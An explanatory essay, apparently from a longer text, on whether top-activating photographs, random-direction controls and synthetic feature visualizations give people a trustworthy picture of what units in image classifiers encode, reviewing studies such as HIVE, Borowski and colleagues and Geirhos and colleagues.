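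Larger experiments have tested a different kind of explanation, of why a classifier assigned a particular photograph to a particular category. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four explanation methods in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, which colour the regions of a photograph that counted towards the decision. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches from training images.

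In their agreement task, a participant saw one decision with its explanation and judged whether the decision was correct. The experimenters used bird species that non-experts can't easily tell apart, as well as ordinary ImageNet photographs, and hid the category names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. Participants accepted these shares of the decisions:

| Explanation | Photographs | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
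|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong decisions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the design doesn't establish that the explanations caused it. The study had no comparison group without explanations, because with the names hidden that group would have had no basis for judging. Participants may tend to answer "yes", or assume that a classifier is usually right, which is often sensible. The small gaps between the two columns are more informative, because they mean that the explanations for wrong decisions looked nearly as good as those for correct ones.

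A second task made it harder to just agree. Participants saw four possible categories for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With GradCAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. For BagNet, the figures were 45.6 and 32.0 per cent. The heatmaps therefore hardly helped people notice the classifier's mistakes.

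Participants also rated how well they understood the method, and their ratings fell slightly after they learned how they had done. Several wrote that they had expected to do better, and nobody wrote that they had expected to do worse. These results concern explanations of decisions, and labeling a unit is a different task. But they show that people can find a picture convincing even when it gives them little help in spotting an error, and a row of top-activating images carries the same risk.

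### Choosing which units to show

A researcher who judges every unit without bias can still mislead readers by selecting which units to print. Suppose a layer has 2,048 units, none of which encodes a nameable concept, and 1 per cent look coherent by chance. That gives about 20 units, enough to fill several figures with convincing examples. One per cent is a reasonable assumption, since annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT found a pattern in 14 per cent of random sets of sentences.

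Suppose instead that 200 of the 2,048 units do encode a nameable concept, and about 18 more look as if they do by chance. A figure with six hand-picked units could look the same in both cases, so readers can't use it to tell which is true. They could use the number of coherent units among all those inspected, which would be about 20 in the first case and about 218 in the second. A paper that shows its best units without this number omits the one observation that might have refuted its claim about the layer.

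Statisticians face the same problem whenever they test many hypotheses at once, and a common solution is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of even one false discovery among 2,048 units below 5 per cent, the researcher would need a criterion that a meaningless unit passes only about once in 41,000 cases. Judging that nine images seem to have something in common is a far looser criterion. More simply, the researcher could show randomly chosen units beside the selected ones, as Borowski and colleagues did with participants, or check how often random directions in the same layer look equally coherent.

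Circuits give a researcher more candidates to choose from. A circuit is a group of units whose connecting weights appear to compute something together, such as a curve detector that draws on line detectors in the layer before. Two successive layers with 512 units each form 262,144 pairs of units, and some of those pairs will have weights that fit a plausible explanation. Critics within AI safety research object that *Zoom In* (Olah et al.) presents selected circuits without correcting for the number of candidates. They also complain that the feature visualizations in well-known papers are much clearer than the typical picture from a deep layer. A field that judges its methods by such examples will favour methods that work well in the best case, regardless of how well they work on the average unit.

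### Intuition as a starting point

The usual defence of selected examples is that exploratory work needs hypotheses, and a striking unit is a good place to find one. The critics accept this, and they consider the later tests of curve detectors thorough, though they point out that detecting curves is a simple task. The defence justifies offering the examples as hypotheses, but not drawing conclusions about the network from them alone.

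Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, call intuition an indispensable first step but object to leaving it unverified. They say a vivid picture can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the unit faithfully, and they compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they are already inclined to see. They advise researchers to "question their 'wow'" and to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

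Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods for making heatmaps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's output. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that many methods still produced nearly the same heatmap. Some heatmaps also closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. People find edges meaningful, so a heatmap that traces the outline of a cat looks right even when it contains no information about how the network recognised the cat. Researchers who trusted such heatmaps saw what they hoped to see, and would have seen it with an untrained network too. Comparing heatmaps from the trained and random networks tests whether a method depends on what the network learned.

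Leavitt and Morcos think that "feature-selective neurons exist" is a weak hypothesis, because we can find such neurons without learning much about whether the network needs them. They show how to strengthen it by making predictions that could turn out false. If selectivity in single units is necessary for accuracy, removing the units selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and removing the more selective ones should lower it more. If the network instead spreads its information about curves over many units, suppressing the right combination of units should do more damage than removing any single one.

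In their own experiments, they discouraged selectivity for categories during training and found that networks could do without much of it, and sometimes performed better with less. This counts against the idea that networks need category-selective units to work. It doesn't show that any particular unit in an ordinary network is unused, because a network trained under different conditions may solve the problem differently.

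Researchers can also test a label in a way that could prove it wrong. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) treats each label as a hypothesis and tests it on new photographs of the concept from Google Images. It accepts the label only if at least 80 per cent of those photographs bring the neuron to at least 80 per cent of its maximum activation, though it acknowledges that both cut-offs are ad hoc. The label "crosswalk" passed for one neuron, with 88.7 per cent of the photographs reaching the required activation.

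*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) applies the same test to labels from three methods. It confirmed 27 labels proposed by the language model GPT-4, 20 from a method that reasons over background knowledge, and 8 from CLIP-Dissect. Each method had labelled every neuron studied, so at least 19 of CLIP-Dissect's labels failed. As a positive hypothesis test, it can reject labels that are too broad, but it would still accept "crosswalk" for a neuron that responds to any parallel stripes, unless someone also tested images of other striped things, such as piano keys.

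## Would a random direction look just as meaningful?

Testing a label such as "piano keys" requires new images, but a researcher can also rank the images she already has by a random mixture of units or by a unit in an untrained network. If the top images look just as coherent, the coherence of her original unit's top images doesn't show that it encodes a concept. A figure with only the unit's top-activating images leaves out this comparison.

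### Directions in activation space

A layer with $n$ units gives every image $x$ a list of $n$ activations, $a(x) = (a_1(x), \dots, a_n(x))$. This list is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, called activation space. A direction in that space is a list of weights $v$ whose squares add up to 1, and an image's score in that direction is

$$s_v(x) = v \cdot a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, a_i(x)$$

A unit is the direction that gives that unit a weight of 1 and every other unit a weight of 0, so ranking images by a unit's activation is one case of ranking them by a direction.

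Take an invented layer with only two units, one that responds to grass and one that responds to dogs. The last two columns score four photographs in two mixed directions:

| Photograph | Grass unit | Dog unit | Direction (0.6, 0.8) | Direction (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf green | 9 | 0 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Poodle on a sofa | 0 | 9 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Spaniel on a lawn | 7 | 7 | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| Empty street | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

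With a whole dataset of such photographs, the top images for the direction (0.6, 0.8) would show dogs on grass, and those for (0.8, −0.6) would show grass without dogs. Both directions are easy to name, although the layer has no unit for either.

To pick a random direction in a layer of 512 units, a program draws 512 numbers from a bell curve and scales them so that their squares add up to 1. A typical weight is then about 0.04, positive or negative, so no single unit determines the ranking.

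### The comparison from 2013

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched images held out from training for those that scored highest on single units, and then for those that scored highest on random directions. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a straight diagonal stroke. The top images for random directions looked just as orderly. For one direction, they shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers repeated the test with AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, and the top images again looked meaningful for both single units and random directions.

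"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) concluded that random combinations of units in the high layers are as easy to interpret as single units, and that the information about meaning probably belongs to the activation space as a whole.

The evidence for this is weak. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye, without independent raters, and did not report how many random directions failed to look coherent. They also named the rows after seeing them. They described one random direction as "sensitive to upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", which is loose enough to fit many digits. But they described one of the single units just as loosely, which makes the comparison awkward for anyone who labels units by inspection. If a row of similar images is enough to certify a unit, it is also enough to certify a random direction whose row looks equally good, and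 a layer has infinitely many random directions.

### Why a random direction can look coherent

A trained classifier tends to place photographs of the same category close together in its later layers. In an extreme case, 1,000 categories with 50 photographs each would form 1,000 tight, well-separated clusters. For almost any direction, one cluster would lie further along it than all the others, so the top nine photographs would come from that cluster. A researcher who chose the direction at random would still see nine teapots or nine beagles. Real clusters are looser and overlap, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree, as in Bolukbasi and colleagues' account of BERT.

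This affects which baseline a researcher should use. Suppose raters find a common theme in the top images of 80 out of 100 units. Suppose also that a unit which encodes a concept always looks coherent, and that any other unit looks coherent with some baseline probability $b$. The number of units that encode a concept, $m$, then follows from

$$m + b\,(100 - m) = 80$$

If the baseline comes from sets of randomly chosen images, it might be 14 per cent, as it was for BERT's sentences. Then $m$ is about 77, so nearly all the coherent units are genuine. If the researcher instead uses random directions as her baseline, and 70 per cent of them look coherent, $m$ falls to about 33. The other 47 coherent units would be no more remarkable than a random direction, and she couldn't tell from their top images which ones they were.

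Comparing a neuron's top images with random images only tests whether the top images have something in common. The top images for most random directions may too, so random images are the wrong baseline.

### Rotating a layer

The 70 per cent figure is invented. There is evidence that units do better than random directions in at least one respect. Network Dissection, the automatic labelling method, can score random directions the same way it scores units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) uses it to compare two hypotheses. The first is that interpretability belongs to the representation as a whole, in which case random directions should be about as interpretable as units. The second is that units are special, in which case interpretability should fall when random directions replace them.

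The experiment applied a random rotation $Q$ to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. A rotation replaces every unit with a mixture of units but loses no information, because a later layer could rotate its own weights $w$ in the same way and compute exactly what it did before:

$$(Qw) \cdot (Qa) = w \cdot a$$

After the rotation, the layer had detectors for 80 per cent fewer concepts. Partial rotations caused smaller reductions, and a full rotation also reduced interpretability in two other AlexNets, one of them trained on ImageNet. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites this finding as evidence that units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do, and treats a unit's importance for classification as a separate question.

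One likely reason for the difference is that a network sets negative values to zero in each unit separately, so training doesn't treat all directions alike. The result also doesn't flatly contradict Szegedy and colleagues, because they looked at a few top images in each row, while Network Dissection measures how well the area where a unit fires overlaps with a marked concept. A random direction's top nine photographs can look similar even if the area where it fires matches the concept poorly in each of them.

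But the 80 per cent depends on the method. Network Dissection can only find concepts that its annotators marked, and its labels don't always hold for other photographs, as Gale and colleagues found with its bus detectors. The figure also counts distinct concepts, so ten directions that all detect grass would count as one.

### Directions learned from the data

Units may beat random directions and still be a poor choice of directions to label. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction in which activations vary most from image to image:

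$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \mathrm{Var}\big(v \cdot a(x)\big)$$

Each further component is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

For each neuron or component, Dey and colleagues picked a series of points along it, from low to high, and found the image patches with activations closest to each point. Placed in a row, these patches should change gradually from left to right. They showed 22 participants two versions of the row, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and asked them to pick the one with a coherent transition. Someone who can't tell the two apart hasn't understood what changes along the direction. Because the patches cover the whole range, a participant can't succeed just by finding a theme among those with the highest activations. In every layer, participants did better on average with components than with neurons. The gap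 was largest in the second convolutional layer and in the first two fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the entire previous layer.

Dey and colleagues also report that 42 principal components account for 80 per cent of the variance in the first fully connected layer, whereas the same share takes 2,782 neurons. Only the size of that difference is informative, because no set of directions at right angles can account for more variance than the same number of leading principal components. The definition of principal components doesn't guarantee the result with participants. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components also hurt the network's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

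In a larger study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used the forced-choice task to compare neurons with directions from dictionary learning. Dictionary learning methods, such as sparse autoencoders, re-express a layer's activity as combinations of learned patterns. One reason to use these methods is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units, so that a single unit helps represent several unrelated features.

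An earlier version of the study, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), describes how the researchers chose the directions, starting from 80 neurons in ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and factorised the layer's activations on those images into a few patterns with non-negative weights. They kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. If a neuron's top images are mostly dogs with some cars, this procedure can separate the two and keep the dog pattern.

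Each set of reference images had nine that scored high and nine that scored low, for either the neuron or the learned direction. The 2024 version reports 15,720 responses from 560 participants, who found the learned directions easier, especially in the deepest layers. The published version reports 481 participants and adds a second network, VGG-16, with the same overall result. In that version, ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG-16 when people judged learned directions, but the difference didn't show when they judged neurons.

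Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could take a shortcut in this kind of task. If all the low-scoring images show monkeys, a participant may reject the query with a monkey in it without working out what the high-scoring images share. To prevent this, their second experiment used low-scoring images from the same categories as the high-scoring ones, or from the nearest broader categories when that was impossible. The advantage of learned directions remained.

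Some of that advantage comes from the procedure, which looks for a consistent pattern within a mixed set of images. To check whether the network relies on the pattern, the researchers set the activation along each direction or neuron to zero and measured how far the score for the image's category fell. The score fell further for learned directions than for neurons, and a more consistent selection of images wouldn't explain that difference.

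Neither study tested random directions on people. They show that units aren't the most interpretable directions in these networks, but not that any direction would be just as interpretable. Together with the rotation experiment, they suggest that units are more interpretable than random directions and less interpretable than learned ones, although the three studies measured interpretability in different ways.

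### Networks with random weights

An untrained network is a more demanding test of the method, since it has learned no concepts. Adebayo and colleagues used one to test heatmaps. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely make this comparison. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, so it found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations.

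Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged each layer's output over the words of a sentence, computed the principal components, and checked whether any correlated with the reviewer's opinion, positive or negative. Several did, at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$. As with the salmon, this could be chance, since one in twenty irrelevant components will pass that threshold.

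Chance is a less convincing explanation for their other result. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's output as input, to predict the opinion, and it did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen. A random network still gives different words different outputs, so a sentence's average output carries some information about its words, and words like "awful" are enough to predict a bad review. The probe found real information that came from the text, not from anything BERT had learned.

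Their remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the trained network and $T_b$ the score for copy $b$, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The numerator is the number of randomised copies that do at least as well as the trained network, plus one. The copies can have new random weights, or keep the trained weights and have their representation rotated at random. The rotation amounts to a random-direction control.

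With 20 copies, the trained network has to beat all of them to get below 0.05, because $1/21$ is 0.048 and $2/21$ is 0.095. In a second experiment, on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer passed this test. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. Méloux and colleagues also tested whether a small language model, Pythia-160m, represents where places are on a map. Its final layers did better than randomised ones, even though the randomised copies kept the trained representations of individual words.

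So the test removes some findings and keeps others. With so few copies, it can also miss real findings. The film-review result shows that these probe scores aren't good evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, though BERT may still have done so.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Méloux and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders can produce apparently interpretable features from randomly weighted transformers, the type of network BERT is. Features that are easy to name are therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned, even when they come from a method designed to improve on single neurons.

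The same test could work for units in an image classifier, scored by the share of correct choices in the forced-choice task. A researcher who picks the best unit in a layer would also have to correct for the number of units she tried, which could require more untrained units than people could reasonably rate.

### When a random direction does equally well

The usual reply to these controls is that the world has structure, and a random direction can reflect it. In the example with tight clusters, teapots score highest on one random direction. With a suitable threshold, that direction is active for every teapot and nothing else, so P(concept | active) and P(active | concept) are both 100 per cent. The label "teapot" is therefore correct in the sense of presence and coverage, although nobody trained the network to have that direction.

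The reply is right that a failed control doesn't make a trained unit's label false. Suppose a researcher measures a unit on a random sample of images and finds that it fires for 90 per cent of dogs and almost nothing else. These findings depend only on the unit's own activations and on what the photographs show, so they remain true even if a random direction does equally well.

She can no longer claim, on this evidence, that the unit has a special role. If hundreds of random directions separate dogs from everything else, information about dogs is available throughout the layer. Later layers could get it from many combinations of units, so deleting this one might make no difference. To show that the network relies on the unit, she would have to intervene on it and on random directions of comparable activity, and find that the unit has a larger effect on how the network classifies dogs.

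Comparison with an untrained network tests a different claim, that training produced the pattern. Suppose a unit with random weights happens to respond to large pale areas, and its top nine photographs all show snow. "Snow" might even be a fair description of what activates it in that dataset. But if a trained unit's top photographs look similar, they give no reason to think that the network learned about snow rather than passing on the brightness of the pixels.

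Even if unit 212 beat both controls, that wouldn't settle whether to call it "dog face" or "dog fur".

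## Do natural images or synthetic visualizations help people predict a neuron better?

People can try to predict which of two photographs will activate unit 212 more strongly without deciding whether to label it "dog face" or "dog fur". Researchers can therefore compare two kinds of explanation before they agree on a label, by counting the correct predictions people make with each. Borowski and colleagues compared natural exemplars with synthetic images this way, using Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's 2017 method to make the synthetic images.

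Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted a neuron's responses better with natural exemplars than with synthetic images. This surprised them, as they had included the natural exemplars only as a baseline for the synthetic images to beat. There was good reason to expect the synthetic images to work better, because gradient ascent starts from noise and adds what raises the activation. A synthetic image for a dog unit therefore needn't contain the lawn that appears in so many photographs of dogs.

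### One trial, step by step

The network was InceptionV1, and the units were averaged channels. Unit 212 is again the example, with dogs' faces at the top of its ranking and the fronts of cars from fifteenth place. The participant sees nine reference images on the right of the screen that activate the unit strongly, and nine on the left that give it very low activations. In the middle are two query photographs, such as a terrier facing the camera and a suspension bridge.

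In the synthetic condition, the images on the right might show eyes and snouts repeated among swirls of fur in unnatural colours, while those on the left show blue stripes. The participant decides that the terrier is more like the images on the right. Each query image has buttons numbered 1 to 3, and she clicks the terrier's 2 to record both her choice and medium confidence. She can take as long as she likes. The screen then marks the correct photograph so she can learn from her mistakes.

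In the natural condition, photographs replace all 18 synthetic images. The right-hand side might now show seven dogs and two cars, and the left-hand side bridges and fences. The terrier is an easy choice. If the strongly activating query were a car instead, participants could identify it from the two cars among the references, but someone who had seen only synthetic snouts might pick the bridge.

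The cars can appear among the natural references because the experimenters drew these from roughly the hundred photographs that activated the unit most, not just the top nine. A concept that first appears at rank fifteen therefore has a good chance of being included. The program that made the nine synthetic images also pushed them to differ from one another, but this doesn't guarantee that one of them will look like a car.

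### Results of the two experiments

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. Each judged 45 units in three conditions: with natural reference images, with synthetic ones and with none. Each condition used different query photographs for a given unit, so nobody could reuse an earlier answer. The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units, including 20 from the first. It dropped the condition without references and varied how many reference images people saw.

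| Reference images | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, nine strong and nine weak | 92 ± 2% | 91 ± 3% |
| Synthetic, nine strong and nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 72 ± 4% |
| Natural, one strong | not tested | 73 ± 4% |
| Synthetic, one strong | not tested | 64 ± 5% |
| None | close to 50% | not tested |

The margins are two standard errors of the average over participants. For a single synthetic image, the paper's abstract gives 65 per cent instead of 64. Without references, people did little better than guessing, so they could infer little from the query photographs alone. Synthetic images therefore carry information about a unit, but less that people can use than a handful of photographs does.

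When participants answered correctly, they were also highly confident much more often with natural references than with synthetic ones, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average. A few said the synthetic images were exhausting to make sense of. Inattention is unlikely to explain the errors, because participants in the first experiment missed only 2 of the 180 trials in which one query was a copy of a reference image.

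In the second experiment, participants again did better with natural references than with synthetic ones, but the gap nearly doubled. The score with natural references hardly changed, while the score with synthetic ones fell from the 82 per cent reported in the abstract to 72 per cent. The fall could have several causes, since most of the units and conditions were different and the participants now included people with no background in neural networks. Both figures are needed to judge how well synthetic images work.

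The weakly activating references contributed to these scores. Three participants stressed their importance, and some said they used them to eliminate one of the queries. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people do by elimination alone. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, at place 25,000 out of 50,000. People should then have had to guess, but they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for units in ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for units in ViT-B/32, a newer type of network called a vision transformer.

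So 50 per cent may be too low a baseline for judging how much people learned about what activates a unit. But elimination doesn't fully explain the advantage of natural images. They still led by nine points in the second experiment when participants saw only one strongly activating reference and had no left-hand side to eliminate against.

### Differences between units

Natural images helped people predict better than synthetic ones in most layers, but not for every unit. For the unit that was hardest with synthetic references, people gave four correct answers out of ten with those references and nine with natural ones. For another unit, these scores were reversed.

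With only ten answers per unit, some low scores will be bad luck, but the second case is hard to explain that way. If people had the same 92 per cent chance of success on every unit with natural references, a unit would get four or fewer correct answers about once in 24,000 cases, and the experiment had only 45 units. Natural exemplars helped people very little on at least one unit, which the average doesn't show.

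Borowski and colleagues found that the reference images for the difficult units were often diverse, or shared a feature that didn't match any ordinary concept. Sometimes a query image resembled both sets of reference images. For example, a photograph of a frog had eyes like the images on the left and earthy colours like those on the right. The easy units seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. But the researchers say they were often surprised when participants got a trial right, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

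People's opinions of the synthetic images varied more than one might expect from their scores. In a separate task, participants saw a unit's synthetic images beside photographs that activated it, and rated how intuitive they found the match on a scale from −100 to +100. Although the three units came from examples that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had published as interpretable, the average rating was about neutral, and individual ratings spread widely on both sides. Doing the whole experiment significantly raised the ratings for only one of the three units.

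### Do experts or hand-picked units do better?

The second experiment found no significant difference in performance between ten people who knew convolutional networks and 13 who didn't ($p = 0.44$). Both groups did better with natural images. Experts with more experience of feature visualization tended to score lower on synthetic images in the first experiment but higher in the second.

A modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of 10 and 13 people. But the result doesn't support placing extra trust in an expert's reading of a unit's images. The task is to compare pictures, which nearly everyone has practised all their lives, and knowing how a convolution works doesn't obviously help.

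The first experiment also addressed the worry that researchers publish only their most appealing units. Of its 45 units, 36 were chosen at random and nine were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, mostly from the examples published in 2017. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant for natural references ($p = 0.59$) or synthetic references ($p = 0.18$).

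This result does not rule out an effect of selection. Ten participants judged nine hand-picked units, giving 90 answers in each condition. If the true success rate is 82 per cent and the answers are independent, the observed rate will typically fall within about eight points of it, so noise could hide a five-point advantage. With natural references, people were already close to 100 per cent, which left little room for hand-picked units to do better. When Borowski and colleagues combined the two kinds of reference image in one analysis, they found a significant advantage for hand-picked units ($p = 0.035$). They conclude that the effect, if there is one, is small.

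That conclusion is about prediction, but researchers usually hand-pick units to support a claim about labels. Participants could score perfectly on unit 212 in this task, since dogs and cars are both easy to tell from bridges, but no single concept describes the unit. So even if random units are nearly as predictable as hand-picked ones, they may not be nearly as easy to name.

### Queries from the two ends of the ranking

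Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy to find out how helpful the images could be at best. With nine references on each side, the strongly activating query always came from places 91 to 110 in the unit's ranking, and the weakly activating one from the bottom 20. All the queries for a unit therefore came from just 40 of the 50,000 photographs. Participants never had to compare two photographs from the middle of the ranking, where most photographs are.

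The experimenters also measured each channel before the step that sets negative values to zero, which makes the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking larger than it is after that step. A photograph at the bottom can have a strongly negative value at some position, while another has a slightly negative one, but the next layer receives zero from both. Part of the contrast that made the task easy is therefore missing from the rest of the network.

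For these reasons, the scores of 82 and 92 per cent are roughly an upper bound on how well such images help people predict a unit. Borowski and colleagues warn that synthetic images may help less when the activations are less extreme. The bound is only approximate because better settings for the synthetic images in each layer might raise the scores. A researcher checking whether a label holds over a unit's whole range can't use 92 per cent as an estimate of how often the label will be right.

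### Is the comparison fair?

The queries and the natural references are both photographs, so a participant may be able to match a beagle to other beagles without knowing what activates the unit. Borowski and colleagues say on their project page that the task is to decide which of the two central images is more similar to those on the right. Synthetic images have colours and textures unlike those of any photograph, which makes that comparison harder. Participants might predict better with natural references for this reason alone.

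Borowski and colleagues defend testing on photographs because people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. They add that advocates of synthetic images often claim these images show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because they are free from the limits of real photographs. If so, people should have been able to use that precision to predict the unit's response to photographs.

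The first half of the reply is convincing. Someone who wants to know which other photographs will activate a unit should look at photographs, even if the method is simple. The second half is weaker, because precise knowledge of the unit hardly helps in these trials. Suppose the synthetic images had correctly shown that unit 212 responds to muzzles and not to fur. That wouldn't help a participant choose between a terrier and a suspension bridge, since the terrier has both and the bridge has neither. The participant would need a query with fur but no muzzle to benefit from it. The experiment therefore shows that natural exemplars are better for telling apart the two ends of a ranking, but it doesn't show which kind of image gives people a better idea of what causes the unit to activate.

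The synthetic images activated their units about ten times as strongly as the natural ones, far outside the range that photographs reach. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping gradient ascent as soon as a synthetic image matched the activation of the natural ones, but the resulting images had low contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. With this method, images apparently become recognisable only once their activation exceeds the natural range, which is a reason to doubt that they show how a unit responds to photographs.

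### How the network processes synthetic images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined whether synthetic images activate a unit through different units in the earlier layers than photographs do. If so, a person studying a synthetic image would learn about a pathway that photographs rarely activate.

They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one ImageNet category, so it is known what each unit should respond to. If a synthetic image for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. To test this, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce in a layer, which is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They compared three kinds of pair: two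 photographs of the same category, two photographs of different categories, and a photograph with a synthetic image for its category.

Photographs of different categories have some similarity too, so the raw correlation is hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues put it on a scale between the two kinds of photograph pair:

$$\text{relative similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

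If two cat photographs correlate at 0.5 in some layer, a cat and an aeroplane at 0.3, and a cat photograph and a synthetic cat at 0.32, the relative similarity is 0.1. In that layer, the synthetic cat would be hardly more like a cat than an aeroplane is. (These numbers are invented.)

The measured values were close to zero throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges and colours. But the middle layers are supposed to contain detectors for parts of objects, and a synthetic image that explains how the network recognises cats should activate the same detectors as a photograph of a cat.

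Ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result. A control experiment used photographs from other collections in place of the ImageNet photographs in the two baseline comparisons, including one collection made up entirely of categories that ImageNet lacks. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two photographs of the same unfamiliar category much more similarly than it processed synthetic images and ImageNet photographs. Synthetic images may still be far stranger to the network than any of these photographs.

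Geirhos and colleagues offer this as a candidate explanation for why people predict better with natural images. It fits, but their comparison covers ten categories and only last-layer units, whereas Borowski and colleagues tested units in earlier layers, whose synthetic images pass through fewer layers to reach the unit. Neither study measured both people's predictions and the network's processing of synthetic images for the same units. The explanation would be stronger if people had the most trouble with the units whose synthetic images the network processes least like photographs.

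Natural exemplars pass the layer-by-layer check automatically because they are photographs, but that doesn't make them trustworthy explanations. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass the check, but viewers would think the unit detects cows.

They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

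### What can one infer from a maximum?

A better way of making synthetic images could lead a network to process them more like photographs. But it wouldn't solve the more basic problem that we can learn little about a function's other values from its highest one. A strongly activating image only shows one input for which a unit's activation is high.

Suppose the activation of a unit depends only on $x$, the share of the picture that a dog's face fills, from 0 to 1. Here are two units with that property:

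$$f(x) = x^4, \qquad g(x) = 1 - (1-x)^4$$

| Share of the picture | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of $f$ | 0 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Activation of $g$ | 0 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 when there is no dog and their maximum of 1 when the face fills the picture. Their most and least activating images are identical. But for a face that fills half the picture, $f$ is almost silent and $g$ is almost at its maximum. Whatever activation $p$ someone predicts for that picture from the two extremes, she will be wrong by at least half the difference for one of the units:

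$$\max\big(|f(0.5) - p|,\; |g(0.5) - p|\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,|f(0.5) - g(0.5)| \approx 0.44$$

She could do almost as well without thinking, because a prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They assume that an observer knows where a function has its minimum and maximum and what those two values are, and may use any rule at all to predict the rest. They then ask whether some rule is guaranteed to work, given what else she knows about the function:

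| What else the observer knows | Can she reliably predict other activations? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No |
| It is convex, or bowl-shaped | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Only whether they are nearer the maximum or the minimum, and only if the rate is low |
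| It is linear, with several inputs | Not in general |
| It is a straight line, with one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

Where the answer is no, it is no even for predicting whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. The condition about the rate of change limits how fast a function can climb. If it can barely climb fast enough to get from its minimum to its maximum, it has to follow nearly a straight line between them. If it can climb twice as fast as necessary, it can stay at its minimum until halfway and then rise, or rise immediately and stay at its maximum.

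The linear case with several inputs may be the surprising one, and it bears on the choice of a label. Let $x_1$ be the amount of fur in a photograph and $x_2$ the amount of lawn, both between 0 and 1, and compare two more invented units:

$$u = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,(1 - x_2), \qquad v = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,(1 - x_2)$$

Units $u$ and $v$ both activate most for fur without lawn and least for lawn without fur. Anyone who saw only these extremes would call them both fur units. For a dog on a lawn, however, $u$ has an activation of 0.9 and $v$ of 0.1, because $v$ mostly responds to the absence of lawn.

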